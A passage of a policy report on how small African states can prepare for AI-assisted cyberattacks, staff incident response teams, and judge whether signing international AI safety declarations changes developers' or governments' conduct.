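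The other common failure is that no developer reads the results of a good test. Researchers publish a dataset, other researchers cite it, and the model keeps giving the same answers. Testers can avoid this by choosing a product that a bank or ministry in the country pays for, and by sending its developer the failed answers with the exact version, the date and a deadline for a reply. They should then run the same questions on the next version. If that version also fails, the ministry has local evidence for barring the model from that use.

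## Preparing for incidents that start abroad

A ministry can bar a model from its hospitals and banks, but criminals abroad can still use that model to attack them. A state with limited regulatory capacity has almost no say in how developers build or guard frontier models, but it has far more influence over the damage from an attack, which depends on domestic matters such as whether a bank has installed last month's security updates and keeps a copy of its records that an attacker can't reach.

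Yearly losses roughly equal the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average cost of a success. If criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year on a country's banks, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs Sh5 million, the loss is Sh100 million. If cheap AI triples the attempts, the loss rises to Sh300 million. If the banks then cut the success rate to 0.5 per cent and halve the cost of each success, it falls to Sh37.5 million. AI may also raise the success rate, which would make the real gain smaller.

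### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers use software originally designed for testing an organisation's defences, which lets AI agents search a target exhaustively, try each weakness and learn from failures. They combine it with cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one such tool, Artex.

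The NCSC found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An agent may now take only minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks also leave many traces, so a team that reads its system logs can usually detect them, although later tools may be stealthier.

This is encouraging for a small state, since the defences are well known and mostly cheap. But they need staff, and INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) shows how few there are in Africa. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, surveyed its African members about 2025, and 36 of 49 replied. Many cybercrime units have fewer than ten staff, and 94 per cent of agencies lack enough tools for examining digital evidence. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the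 internet for insecure systems, found more than 6,000 exploitable weaknesses across the continent. The most targeted systems included outdated routers and remote-access software with publicly known flaws.

Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025. INTERPOL estimates that direct damage in 2025 was at least $5 billion, so victims reported at most about a tenth of it. Some of the rise in reported losses may come from better reporting.

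Officials should be careful with INTERPOL's (2026) statement, in its August press release, that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes in Africa. In the full report, the 55 is the sum of 47 per cent for "occasionally" and 8 per cent for "frequently", in a chart that also has "rarely", "never" and "not sure". These look like agencies' answers about how often they see AI in their cases, so the figure is probably a share of agencies, not of crimes.

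*Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), an African Arguments analysis published on allAfrica, repeated the 55 per cent figure, but its main point, that Africa's problem is readiness, doesn't depend on that figure. Of the countries INTERPOL surveyed, 83 per cent already have a dedicated cybercrime law.

### Ghana's bank outages

On 27 November 2026, customers of four Ghanaian banks reported trouble with mobile banking and USSD, the short-code menus that work on any phone, according to The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026). At a bankers' dinner the next day, the central bank's governor, Johnson Asiama, spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work together. The central bank has not confirmed that the attackers used AI.

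Greig (2026), in *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions*, reported that the incidents affected dozens of banks and that some outages lasted a week. The central bank saw no sign that attackers had compromised deposits. Banks extended their branch hours, the authorities lowered daily limits on accounts and mobile money wallets, and some apps went offline. A central bank can prepare such measures without knowing which model the attackers will use. It should also decide when to lift them, because low limits hurt traders who pay their suppliers by phone.

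On 29 November, Ghana's Cyber Security Authority said it was working with the central bank, commercial banks, the interbank payment system and telecoms companies (Ghanaian Times, *Cyber Security Authority assures public of coordinated response*, 2026). President John Mahama then ordered a task force under the Authority. Its members include several of the same bodies, plus the police and the National Signals Bureau (allAfrica, *Ghana*, 2026). The task force's preliminary report is due within a week of the order.

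Ghana was better prepared than most, with a coordinating authority and a law that requires reports within 24 hours, but it still had to assemble a new group during the crisis. If some outages were already a week old on 30 November, they began days before the first official statements. The times of the banks' first reports would show whether the authority knew about the outages during that gap.

### Five steps, from the cheapest

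A national response team, often called a CERT or CIRT, receives reports of attacks, warns other organisations and helps coordinate repairs. The costs below are estimates based on the earlier figure of Sh6 million a year for a specialist. They cover the team's spending, while banks and ministries pay for their own repairs.

| Step | Yearly cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Sh0.5 million | An on-call allowance of Sh1,500 a night |
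| Reporting form | Sh2 million | A third of a post to read and follow up reports |
| Patching routine | Sh3 million | Half a post to scan, warn and check again |
| Agreements with foreign teams | Sh3.5 million | A quarter of a post and four trips |
| Rehearsal | Sh4 million | Two officers for a month, a venue and travel |

The five steps would cost a total of Sh13 million, or about $100,000, a year. In August 2025 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, stopped cargo clearance at Nigeria's main ports. It caused an estimated $18 million in storage fees, according to INTERPOL. That is about 180 times the annual cost of the five steps, though nobody can show that they would have prevented the attack.

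#### The contact point

The state publishes one phone number and one email address, both assigned to a post so that they still work after the person in that post resigns. The duty officer keeps a list of security contacts at banks, telecoms companies, response teams in neighbouring countries, cloud companies and the developers whose models public bodies use.

Calling the developer can help if the attackers are using a commercial model through a stolen or resold account, because the developer may be able to close the account once it has the times and internet addresses. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model, so if the attackers are using one, the officer should spend the time helping the victims.

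A small team should start with an on-call rota, in which an officer answers the phone from home. A staffed desk would answer faster, but keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five employees once leave is included. That is most of a unit of eight. The officer's supervisor should call the number one Saturday night each quarter to check that the officer answers.

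#### The reporting form

By INTERPOL's count, only five African countries set a deadline for disclosing attacks. Ghana allows 24 hours, and Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa allow 72. In a survey published in 2025, INTERPOL found that 30 per cent of the African countries it asked had an incident reporting system.

A short reporting deadline gives other banks time to protect themselves, but the first reports contain little. A longer one makes the reports more useful, but they may come too late, since an AI agent can try the same weakness on every bank in the country overnight. A two-part form avoids most of this problem. Within 24 hours, the victim reports the time, the service affected, whether the attack is spreading and what help it needs. Within 72 hours, it adds how the attackers got in and what they took. If the form asks whether AI was involved, it should offer "unknown" as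 an answer, because most victims won't know.

Companies hide attacks partly to protect their reputation. The regulator can promise not to name companies that report on time, and not to fine them for having been attacked. The promise should not cover negligence, or a bank could ignore security for years and escape punishment by reporting promptly. If the police have dozens of cases and the response team has received no reports, companies either don't trust the reporting system or don't know it exists.

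#### The patching routine

The national incident response team lists the systems whose failure would stop payments, electricity, customs or hospital care, and finds out who maintains each one. It then checks which of these systems outsiders can reach over the internet. Shadowserver sends national teams free reports of exposed systems in their countries.

The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC expects a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive said major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in one update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, had more than a thousand fixes in a month. A small team cannot treat all of these as emergencies, but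 it can require owners to fix exposed systems within days when attackers are already using a flaw, and leave the rest to a monthly round.

A rushed update can break hospital equipment, so engineers can test it first on a spare machine. If testing takes more than a few days, they can disconnect the exposed system from the internet. Backups matter as much as updates. After a suspected ransomware attack in August 2025 compromised monitoring systems for Uganda's power grid, the transmission company used its backups to restore service.

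The routine has failed if nobody acts on the team's warnings. Finding the same flaw at the same address in three monthly scans is a sign of this.

#### Agreements with foreign teams

In INTERPOL's survey, 89 per cent of respondents named cross-border cooperation as the biggest barrier to successful investigations. To use foreign evidence in court, prosecutors need formal legal assistance, which can take months. But response teams can warn each other about a hostile internet address within the hour with only a short written arrangement. During a 2025 INTERPOL operation, for example, authorities froze the destination account before fraudsters could take $7.9 million from a petroleum company in Senegal.

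INTERPOL rates coordination between response teams as high in East Africa and underdeveloped in Central Africa. Kenya should therefore build on its links with neighbours, while a Central African state may do better to start with one strong partner further away. Some partners have other interests; the NCSC, for instance, is part of a British intelligence agency. The arrangement should cover technical details of attacks and exclude customers' personal data. If the teams exchange only invitations for a year, the arrangement is not working.

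#### The rehearsal

The International Telecommunication Union and INTERPOL ran a drill in Brazzaville in July 2025 that simulated large attacks across several sectors. Joining such a drill is cheap, and participants meet the people they may have to call. But it trains only those who travel. A rehearsal at home shows whether other staff, such as a bank's night manager, know which number to call in an incident.

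Ghana's outages would make a good scenario for an exercise. Four banks lose USSD service on a Friday afternoon, and the participants must decide who lowers the wallet limits, who speaks to the press and what evidence would justify blaming AI. An observer records the time of every call. If the exercise runs without problems, the organisers probably gave participants the answers beforehand.

### What a team of six can handle

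Response teams publish very different numbers. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority reported GH¢209.7 million in cyber-related losses for the first nine months of 2026. Kenya's Communications Authority reported hundreds of millions of intrusion attempts between July and September 2025. Most such attempts are automated and need no human attention, so a team that wants to justify its staff should count the incidents that required staff work.

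A team of six would need a budget of Sh41.5 million (about $320,000), made up of Sh36 million for a year's salaries and Sh5.5 million for the allowances, trips and rehearsal in the table. The five steps would take up about one and a quarter posts, leaving about 8,700 hours a year for incidents if each specialist works 1,840 hours. At 60 hours per incident, the team could handle about 145 serious incidents a year, or just under three a week.

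If attackers hit 24 banks at once, the work would take 1,440 hours, which is all of the team's incident time for more than eight weeks. The team therefore needs signed agreements to borrow engineers from banks, telecoms companies and universities, and the rehearsal should use these agreements.

### Fraud and elections

In Uganda, fraudsters circulated a deepfake video of a prominent public figure promoting an investment scheme. Victims lost more than $2 million before authorities intervened, according to INTERPOL. A fast response would have helped more than deepfake detection software, because the person in the video can say at once that it is false. The contact point should accept reports from people who are impersonated and pass them to banks and mobile money companies, which can stop payments to the accounts named in the video while the police investigate.

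Before Tanzania's 2025 election, attackers took over government-linked social media accounts, and coordinated disinformation followed. INTERPOL does not attribute the attacks to AI. Tanzania then blocked access to X, which also cut off people who might have read a correction there. Before an election, each public body should require a second proof of identity at login and agree with radio stations and telecoms companies on how to send corrections. The electoral commission should correct false claims about voting, because ministers are usually candidates or support one.

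### Access to restricted defensive models

In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It is not clear whether any African organisation took part. A response team can ask Anthropic directly, and Rwanda's government is well placed to do so because it has an agreement with the company.

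Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June. The safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model may also have hindered defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. Whitehead (2026) reported in *US Government Orders Anthropic to Shut Off Access to Claude Fable 5* that, within days of the launch, the US government ordered the company to shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. A response team that uses one American model for its defences should keep a second tool ready, because the US government can cut off access to the first overnight.

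A state outside the programme still benefits when a participant fixes widely used software, if somebody installs the update. Until then the state may be worse off than before, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

Nobody abroad is likely to check the tax portal or mobile money link that a local contractor wrote. The ministry can have a generally available model look for flaws in a copy of the code, with all passwords removed, and have an engineer confirm each finding. Running an open-weight model on the ministry's own machine keeps the code in the country. Several states could also ask together for access to the strongest models, through one response team that checks software for all of them. A ministry should set up its patching routine before doing any of this, and should not spend a year lobbying for the strongest model while its routers run software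 from 2019.

### How weak preparation shows

An assessor can examine a state's preparation in a morning. The assessor first asks the incident team to list its last ten serious incidents and how it learned of each. If the team learned of most of them from newspapers or social media, the reporting form isn't working. The assessor then asks how many incidents there were in the last quarter, by sector. A team that has no number, or that instead cites millions of blocked attempts, does not know its caseload.

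Finally, the assessor names a model that a public hospital uses and asks the duty officer to reach its developer's security staff. With a current contact, the officer should get a reply from a person within a day. If the officer has to start by searching the web for an address, the same would happen during an attack.

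## Whether signing changes global safety or mainly signals

A state that tests models in Kiswahili and keeps its routers up to date protects its own people, and it could do both without signing a safety commitment. Judging the signature itself therefore means asking whether it caused any of this work and whether it makes people outside the country safer. Sceptics see signing as signalling, an act that shows others something about the state, whether or not it has further effects. Supporters reply that signing gives small states a part in writing rules they will later have to follow.

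### What would differ without the signature

The effect of a signature is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened if the state had not signed. Nobody can observe the latter, so an assessor has to estimate it. Dates are the easiest evidence, because a signature cannot have caused anything that began before it. A similar state that did not sign gives a rough idea of what would have happened anyway. Where neither helps, the assessor can search budget requests and cabinet papers for mentions of the declaration.

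A national AI strategy does not show that signing a declaration changed what a government did, because governments that did not sign have written strategies too. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku counts 16 African countries that had launched one by July 2025. Only three African states were at the Bletchley summit, so at least 13 of the 16 wrote their strategies without having signed its declaration.

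Signing makes the world safer only if it changes what the state does, and that in turn changes what a developer or another government does. Suppose, for illustration, that the first change has a one-in-five chance of happening and that the second, if the first happens, has a one-in-twenty chance. Signing then has a one per cent chance of influencing a developer or another government. Sceptics and supporters can both be right, because a one per cent chance of making a widely used model safer is worth a flight and a few days of a minister's time, but probably not a quarter of the working year of the country's only specialist, which the follow-up meetings can take up.

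### Best effort, weakest link or sum of efforts

A global public good benefits every country, whether or not that country helped provide it. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, sorts these goods by whose effort determines how much of them the world gets. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, since one country with a good enough rocket protects everyone. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. Barrett used these examples in a 2007 talk of the same title.

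If q₁ to qₙ are the efforts of n states, the supply of the good is

- best effort: max(q₁, …, qₙ)
- weakest link: min(q₁, …, qₙ)
- sum of efforts: q₁ + … + qₙ

If three states make efforts of 9, 8 and 1, and the third raises its effort to 2, the best effort stays at 9, the total rises from 18 to 19, and the lowest effort doubles. The value of a small state's work therefore varies greatly with whether global safety depends on the best effort, the total or the lowest effort.

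Frontier safety has parts of each kind. Research into testing and controlling models is mostly a best-effort good, because one laboratory's method can serve everyone once it is published. Even so, a review of *Why Cooperate?* notes that best-effort goods also tend to be undersupplied, because leaders would rather leave the cost to other countries that can afford it.

The risk that a dangerous model is released depends on the least careful developer able to build one, and only a few companies and the governments with power over them can reduce it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have no frontier developer, so a promise from them about releases does not change that risk. They can make small but useful contributions to collective safety efforts by reporting incidents and testing models in local languages.

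#### When a lax state could become the weakest link

A developer that wanted to avoid rules at home could try to train its models in a country that has none. For now this would be hard in most low-capacity states, because the United States controls exports of the specialised chips and the electricity would be hard to find. The first phase alone of Microsoft and G42's stalled data centre in Kenya would have used about a thirtieth of the country's installed generating capacity. A company based in California would also remain subject to American law even if its chips were in Africa.

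Hosting a model is easier to move between countries than training one, because running a trained model takes far less hardware. A criminal service that sells access to an open-weight model needs some rented servers and a data centre that ignores complaints. A state with no law on data centres could therefore become a base for misuse long before anyone trains a frontier model there.

For decades, shipowners registered vessels in countries such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands partly for their lighter rules. Those three countries register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, although their citizens own little of it. Inspectors in foreign ports now check ships under any flag, which limits the damage, but no comparable inspection exists for AI models hosted abroad.

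A country that is the weakest link in global safety can usually expect help. Richer countries supported smallpox vaccination in Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in 1977, because a single remaining outbreak threatened them all. AI safety has not attracted the same urgency. All 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on temporary resources, which suggests that donors do not yet see Africa as a source of danger. They are probably right about the risk from training models there, but they may be wrong about the risk from hosting them.

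### The case that signing mainly signals

Sceptics can draw on a standard result in economics from Michael Spence, who showed in 1973 that a signal is informative only if sending it is more burdensome for those who lack the quality it is supposed to show. A declaration with no deadline, reporting duty or penalty is as easy for a careless government to sign as for a careful one. Both will sign, so an outsider cannot tell them apart from the list of names.

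The prestige from signing, meanwhile, comes quickly. Opoku, who supports Kenya's approach, notes that Apolitical, a government newsletter and training company, put the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, on its list of 100 leading figures in government AI in 2025 and 2026. Opoku takes this and similar recognition as a sign of "peer status in global AI governance conversations". Sceptics would agree, but point out that the recognition improves Kenya's standing without making any model safer. The investment gains are less certain, since the data centre that Microsoft and G42 announced in the month of the Seoul summit is still unbuilt.

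Sceptics also point to conduct after signing. The Bletchley Declaration warned of disinformation, and Kenya joined the Seoul statement in May 2024. That June and July, during protests against a tax bill, networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images, some of which implied that Russia was behind the protesters. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, treat this as state abuse of AI. The evidence links the accounts more firmly to the government's side than to a particular office. Neither document gave Kenyan citizens a way to demand an investigation.

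#### Signing with every bloc

Governments endorsed or adopted four international texts on AI in less than eight weeks in autumn 2026, under hosts with very different interests. The first was a declaration made in Riyadh on 15 September, at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics hosted by Saudi Arabia. About sixty ministers and international representatives took part, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). The declaration calls for ethical, safe and sustainable AI, more UNESCO help with national strategies, and particular attention to developing countries, notably in Africa. Finland's call for control of frontier models followed six days later.

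Delegations from 48 of Africa's 54 states attended the third Russia–Africa summit in Moscow on 28 and 29 October, and the participants adopted a separate declaration on the civilian use of AI, according to The Insider's *Putin's African ties* (2026). The declaration promotes fair access to safe AI, joint education programmes and capacity-building. Xinhua's *3rd Russia-Africa Summit adopts declaration calling for multipolar world order, expanded cooperation* (2026) reports that 22 of the countries sent their heads of state. The Paris Call came eleven days after the summit closed, and the Dutch government's list of signatories includes Sierra Leone.

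Most of these texts use the word "safe", but its meaning differs from one to the next. RIA Novosti's *Россия и Африка в декларации поддержали недискриминационные подходы к ИИ* (2026) quotes a passage from the Moscow declaration that supports compatible, non-discriminatory approaches to standards, assessment methods and risk management, along with fair access to markets. A Russian supplier could cite that passage against an African ministry that had barred its model. The ministry's best answer would be that it asks American, Chinese and Russian suppliers the same questions.

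Signing declarations with rival powers is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A country with little bargaining weight has good reason not to choose between Moscow and Paris, and most of these promises are vague enough to keep at the same time. The leaders also seem to know that a text alone is worth little. *Inside the third Russia-Africa Summit* (Musoke, 2026) reports that in Moscow they pressed for a partnership that delivers more than political declarations. The case for insincerity would be stronger if a state had promised mandatory testing in one capital and exemption from it in another. An assessor should first ask the foreign ministry which texts its delegation endorsed, since a delegation can attend a summit without endorsing its texts, and then look for such conflicts.

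### Influence at the United Nations

Supporters argue that signing leads to a seat in the negotiations where governments draft the rules. One of their main examples is the Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted at the UN on 22 September 2024. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, credits Kenya with co-facilitating the negotiations alongside Sweden. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page instead lists Rwanda and Sweden as leading the process from October 2022, and Sweden and Zambia from October 2023.

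African states helped to steer the Compact through ordinary UN diplomacy. Neither Rwanda nor Zambia owed its role to signing the Bletchley Declaration, because Rwanda's turn ended about three weeks before the Bletchley summit opened and Zambia did not attend.

The Compact led to two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, eight of them African (Tombe and Kilungu), who serve in a personal capacity. It published its first report on 1 July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss such findings, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how both bodies would work, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. El Salvador,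 which like Costa Rica was absent from Bletchley, co-chaired the Dialogue with Estonia.

The panel's reports are free to every government, including those that have signed nothing, and they are valuable to a ministry with no testers of its own. A state can also vote in the UN General Assembly without signing a declaration. Africa's 54 states make up 28 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and with eleven allies they could block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. That gives them considerable influence over a text, though Assembly resolutions do not bind developers.

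#### Kenya's resolution on AI and the environment

Kenya's clearest achievement in writing international AI texts came in December 2025, when the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi adopted Kenya's resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems (UNEP/EA.7/Res.9; Coalition for Sustainable AI, *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*). Armenia and the EU and its member states co-sponsored it.

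Negotiations weakened the resolution on AI at the seventh UN Environment Assembly (UNEA-7). Orwongo reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates resisted provisions on environmental impacts over an AI system's whole life, and forced the removal of references to water and energy use. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* calls the final text "less ambitious than what we had hoped for", but says the text gives the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) a clear mandate. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, dissociated itself from every resolution of the session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025*.

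Kenya's resolution added a new subject to the work of UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Few states at its income level have done this in AI. But UNEP has had its headquarters in Nairobi for half a century, and that probably mattered more than signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The resolution also concerns the environment, so it bears much more on data centres than on the severe risks listed in the declaration.

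### The G20 compact and a later treaty

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Africa has two seats in the G20, held by South Africa, a founding member, and the African Union (AU), which joined in September 2023. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda would have to work through the AU.

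South Africa's seat is less secure than it sounds, because President Trump said in November 2025 that the United States, which presides in 2026, would not invite South Africa to that year's summit. Neither seat depends on having signed an AI declaration, but both members can use wording from earlier texts. The AU, for example, could ask Britain to attach a sum of money to the Finnish call's line about access to trusted evaluation in every region. An assessor can compare drafts of the compact to see whether any African proposal survived.

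Supporters also argue that signing now would make it easier to bring states into any later binding treaty on frontier AI, because they would already be attending the meetings. Such a treaty would need to include every plausible host country, or developers could move to those outside it. The ozone treaties offer some support for this view. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained almost no concrete duties, but two years later the same process produced the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

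To prevent havens, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 it offered money to poorer countries that joined. An AI treaty could use chips similarly, by making access depend on membership. A state that had never signed an AI safety declaration would then have much the same reason to join as Kenya, which has signed one.

### Using the text at home

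Citizens can also cite a non-binding text against their own government. The best-known case is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union and its allies accepted human rights commitments that they had no intention of applying. In 1976, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor compliance, and the next year Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia cited the same commitments. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that this did lasting damage to communist rule.

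Governments in the Helsinki process met again in Belgrade and Madrid to review what each had done, which gave dissidents an audience for their reports. The AI declarations have no such review. Each AI summit has had a new host and theme, and Kenya and Nigeria have not been asked at any of them to account for their Bletchley commitments. Kenyan campaigners have had little need to cite summit texts because they can rely on stronger domestic law. The Worldcoin case rested on the Data Protection Act, and the petition about missing safeguards for high-risk AI appealed to constitutional rights to privacy and equality.

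The declarations may be more useful inside government. A ministry official asking the treasury for two new staff posts can say that the president has already promised to develop public sector capability. Budget requests include reasons, so it is easy to check whether anyone has won money this way.

### What studies of treaties found

Political scientists have asked for decades whether treaties change states' behaviour or merely record what states already do. Most of their evidence concerns binding law, so it applies unevenly to declarations.

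George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, explained why high compliance can mean very little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. If a country that would have emitted 100 tonnes of a pollutant accepts a limit of 98 and emits 97, it complies fully with an agreement that required almost no change. Their argument draws on game theory and on cases from arms control, trade and the environment, and it predicts that deeper agreements need enforcement because states have more to gain from cheating on them.

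Even full compliance with the AI declarations is not evidence that signing them had an effect. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, calls for each country to develop its own risk-based policy, and a state can do so by writing the policy it would have written anyway.

Selection is a related problem because the states that sign may be the ones that already meant to comply. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined this problem using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad. After adjusting for unobserved differences between the states that accepted the rule and those that did not, it found that the commitment itself did little to constrain states. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, matching similar states with each other, and still found an effect. Only three African states were at Bletchley, which is too few for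 any statistical method to settle the same dispute about AI.

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that ratified a treaty often had worse records than similar countries that had not, although full democracies tended to do better after ratifying. Hathaway suggested that governments gain credit for ratifying and then face less pressure for real change, because few people monitor what they do afterward.

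Later work cast doubt on the numbers. Christopher Fariss (2014) showed in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that monitors had become stricter, so the same behaviour earned lower scores than before. After he corrected for this, ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better treatment. Hathaway's mechanism still fits AI declarations well, since governments get credit at the summit and nobody scores them afterwards. The statistical finding cannot be extended to AI because no comparable record of states' conduct exists.

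The evidence most favourable to signing comes from *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009), which found that human rights treaties improved governments' conduct on several rights, most of all in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. The treaties put issues on the national agenda, supported lawsuits and gave campaigners a reason to organise. To account for differences between governments that join treaties and those that don't, Simmons used instrumental variables, which are factors such as ratification by neighbouring states that affect whether a government joins but should not directly affect how it behaves.

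A declaration has little effect on lawsuits because nobody can sue under it. It can still set an agenda and help campaigners, though the conditions for this differ between the three states. Kenya and Nigeria have independent organisations that take governments to court, and Freedom House rates both countries "partly free". It rates Rwanda "not free", so a domestic campaign to hold the government to an AI declaration is least likely there.

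#### When states lack the means to comply

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states rarely plan to break their agreements. They fail to comply because the wording is ambiguous, because change takes time, or because they lack staff, knowledge and money. The argument draws on legal practice and case studies, and Downs and colleagues wrote partly in reply to it. It may describe shallow agreements better than deep ones. It applies directly to a small ministry that fails to carry out a clause, because a shortage of specialists has the same effect whether or not the text is binding. The sensible response to such a failure is help, since a penalty would not supply the missing specialists.

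The Montreal Protocol put that idea into practice. Poorer countries that consumed little of the controlled chemicals got ten extra years to meet the limits, and the Multilateral Fund, agreed in 1990, pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund has approved more than $4 billion, and it also supports a small ozone office in about 140 countries. By 2010 these countries had ended nearly all their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals the Protocol first targeted. The trade restrictions and the chemical industry's development of substitutes also contributed.

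None of the AI declarations comes with such a fund. The Multilateral Fund's donors agreed to provide $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year. At the earlier estimate of Sh30 million for a unit of five specialists, ten African states could each have one for about $2.3 million a year, less than one per cent of that annual amount. If richer signatories believed that safety depended on these states, they could act on that belief cheaply by funding such units.

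### Three signatories compared

The table applies the test to the three African states that joined both the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The third column is a judgement, and new documents could change it.

| State | What followed the signature | Would it have happened anyway? | Effect on a developer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Founding seat in the International Network, 2024, and work on its joint tests | Unclear; the signature may have helped | None known |
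| Kenya | National strategy with a planned risk and safety institute, 2025 | Probably, though perhaps without the institute | None known |
| Kenya | UN resolution on AI and the environment, 2025 | Probably, given UNEP's base in Nairobi | None yet; it binds no company |
| Nigeria | National strategy, 2025, and work on the Atlas language model | Probably | None known |
| Nigeria | Penalties against Meta, 2024 and 2025 | Yes; the larger case began in 2021 | Concerned data and competition, not model safety |
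| Rwanda | Agreement with Anthropic and a health programme with OpenAI, 2026 | Probably; its AI policy predates the Bletchley summit | Supply of tools and training; no known change in testing or release |

Kenya's seat in the International Network is the most plausible example of signing having a real effect. All ten founding members had been at Bletchley and had joined the Seoul ministerial statement, so taking part in the summits may have been a practical condition of the invitation. It did not guarantee one, since Nigeria and Rwanda had joined the same texts and were not invited. Kenya also had advantages that did not come from signing. The UN secretary-general appointed Thigo to an advisory body on AI in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and President Ruto made him technology envoy in March 2024.

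Kenyan graders corrected the automated judge's errors in Kiswahili, and their findings improved the network's published methods. No developer has said that it changed a model because of these findings, though one may have done so without announcing it or may still do so. Based on the record so far, there is no good reason to think that Nigeria's or Rwanda's signature changed a developer's conduct.

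### Indicators that both sides could accept

Another strategy or award will not persuade sceptics that signing improves safety, and supporters can fairly object if the only proof accepted is that the world has become safer. Both sides could agree in advance to accept as evidence events that require some sacrifice from the state, that outsiders can date, and that a careless government would be unlikely to bring about.

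1. **A developer changes something.** It alters a model, a safeguard or a release and names the state's evidence as a reason. The same test questions, run on the old and new versions, show a lower rate of unsafe answers.
2. **The state turns down a supplier it depends on.** A regulator limits or refuses a product on safety grounds and publishes its reasons, despite free credits or a promised investment.
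3. **The posts survive.** The national budget pays for the people who assess models for at least two years after the last foreign grant ends, and through a change of minister.
4. **A proposal survives negotiation.** The drafts show that the state wrote a clause that places a duty on developers or their governments, and the clause is still in the final text of a treaty, a law or the G20 compact.
5. **Someone at home uses the signature.** A parliamentary committee, an auditor or a court cites the declaration, and a ministry then does something it had been putting off.
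6. **Richer signatories pay.** A donor funds a specific request that the state made under a declaration's capacity clause, and the work continues after the donor's officials have gone home.

Each result needs a comparison with a country that did not sign. Ghana and Egypt were absent from both Bletchley and Seoul. Ghana already has a cyber authority and a 24-hour reporting rule, so it is a demanding benchmark for Kenya. Egypt, which tests its own language model, could be the benchmark for Nigeria. Either country may have joined later texts, and the assessor should note which ones. If Ghana reaches as many of the six as Kenya does, the 2023 and 2024 signatures probably made little difference.

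The two sides should also agree on a date and on what results would settle the question. For example, the sceptic could agree to concede if, by the end of 2028, Kenya has met at least two of the six, including the first or the fourth, and is ahead of Ghana. The supporter could agree to concede if Kenya has met none by then. Any other result would leave the question open, and each side would then have to say what it expects to see by 2030.
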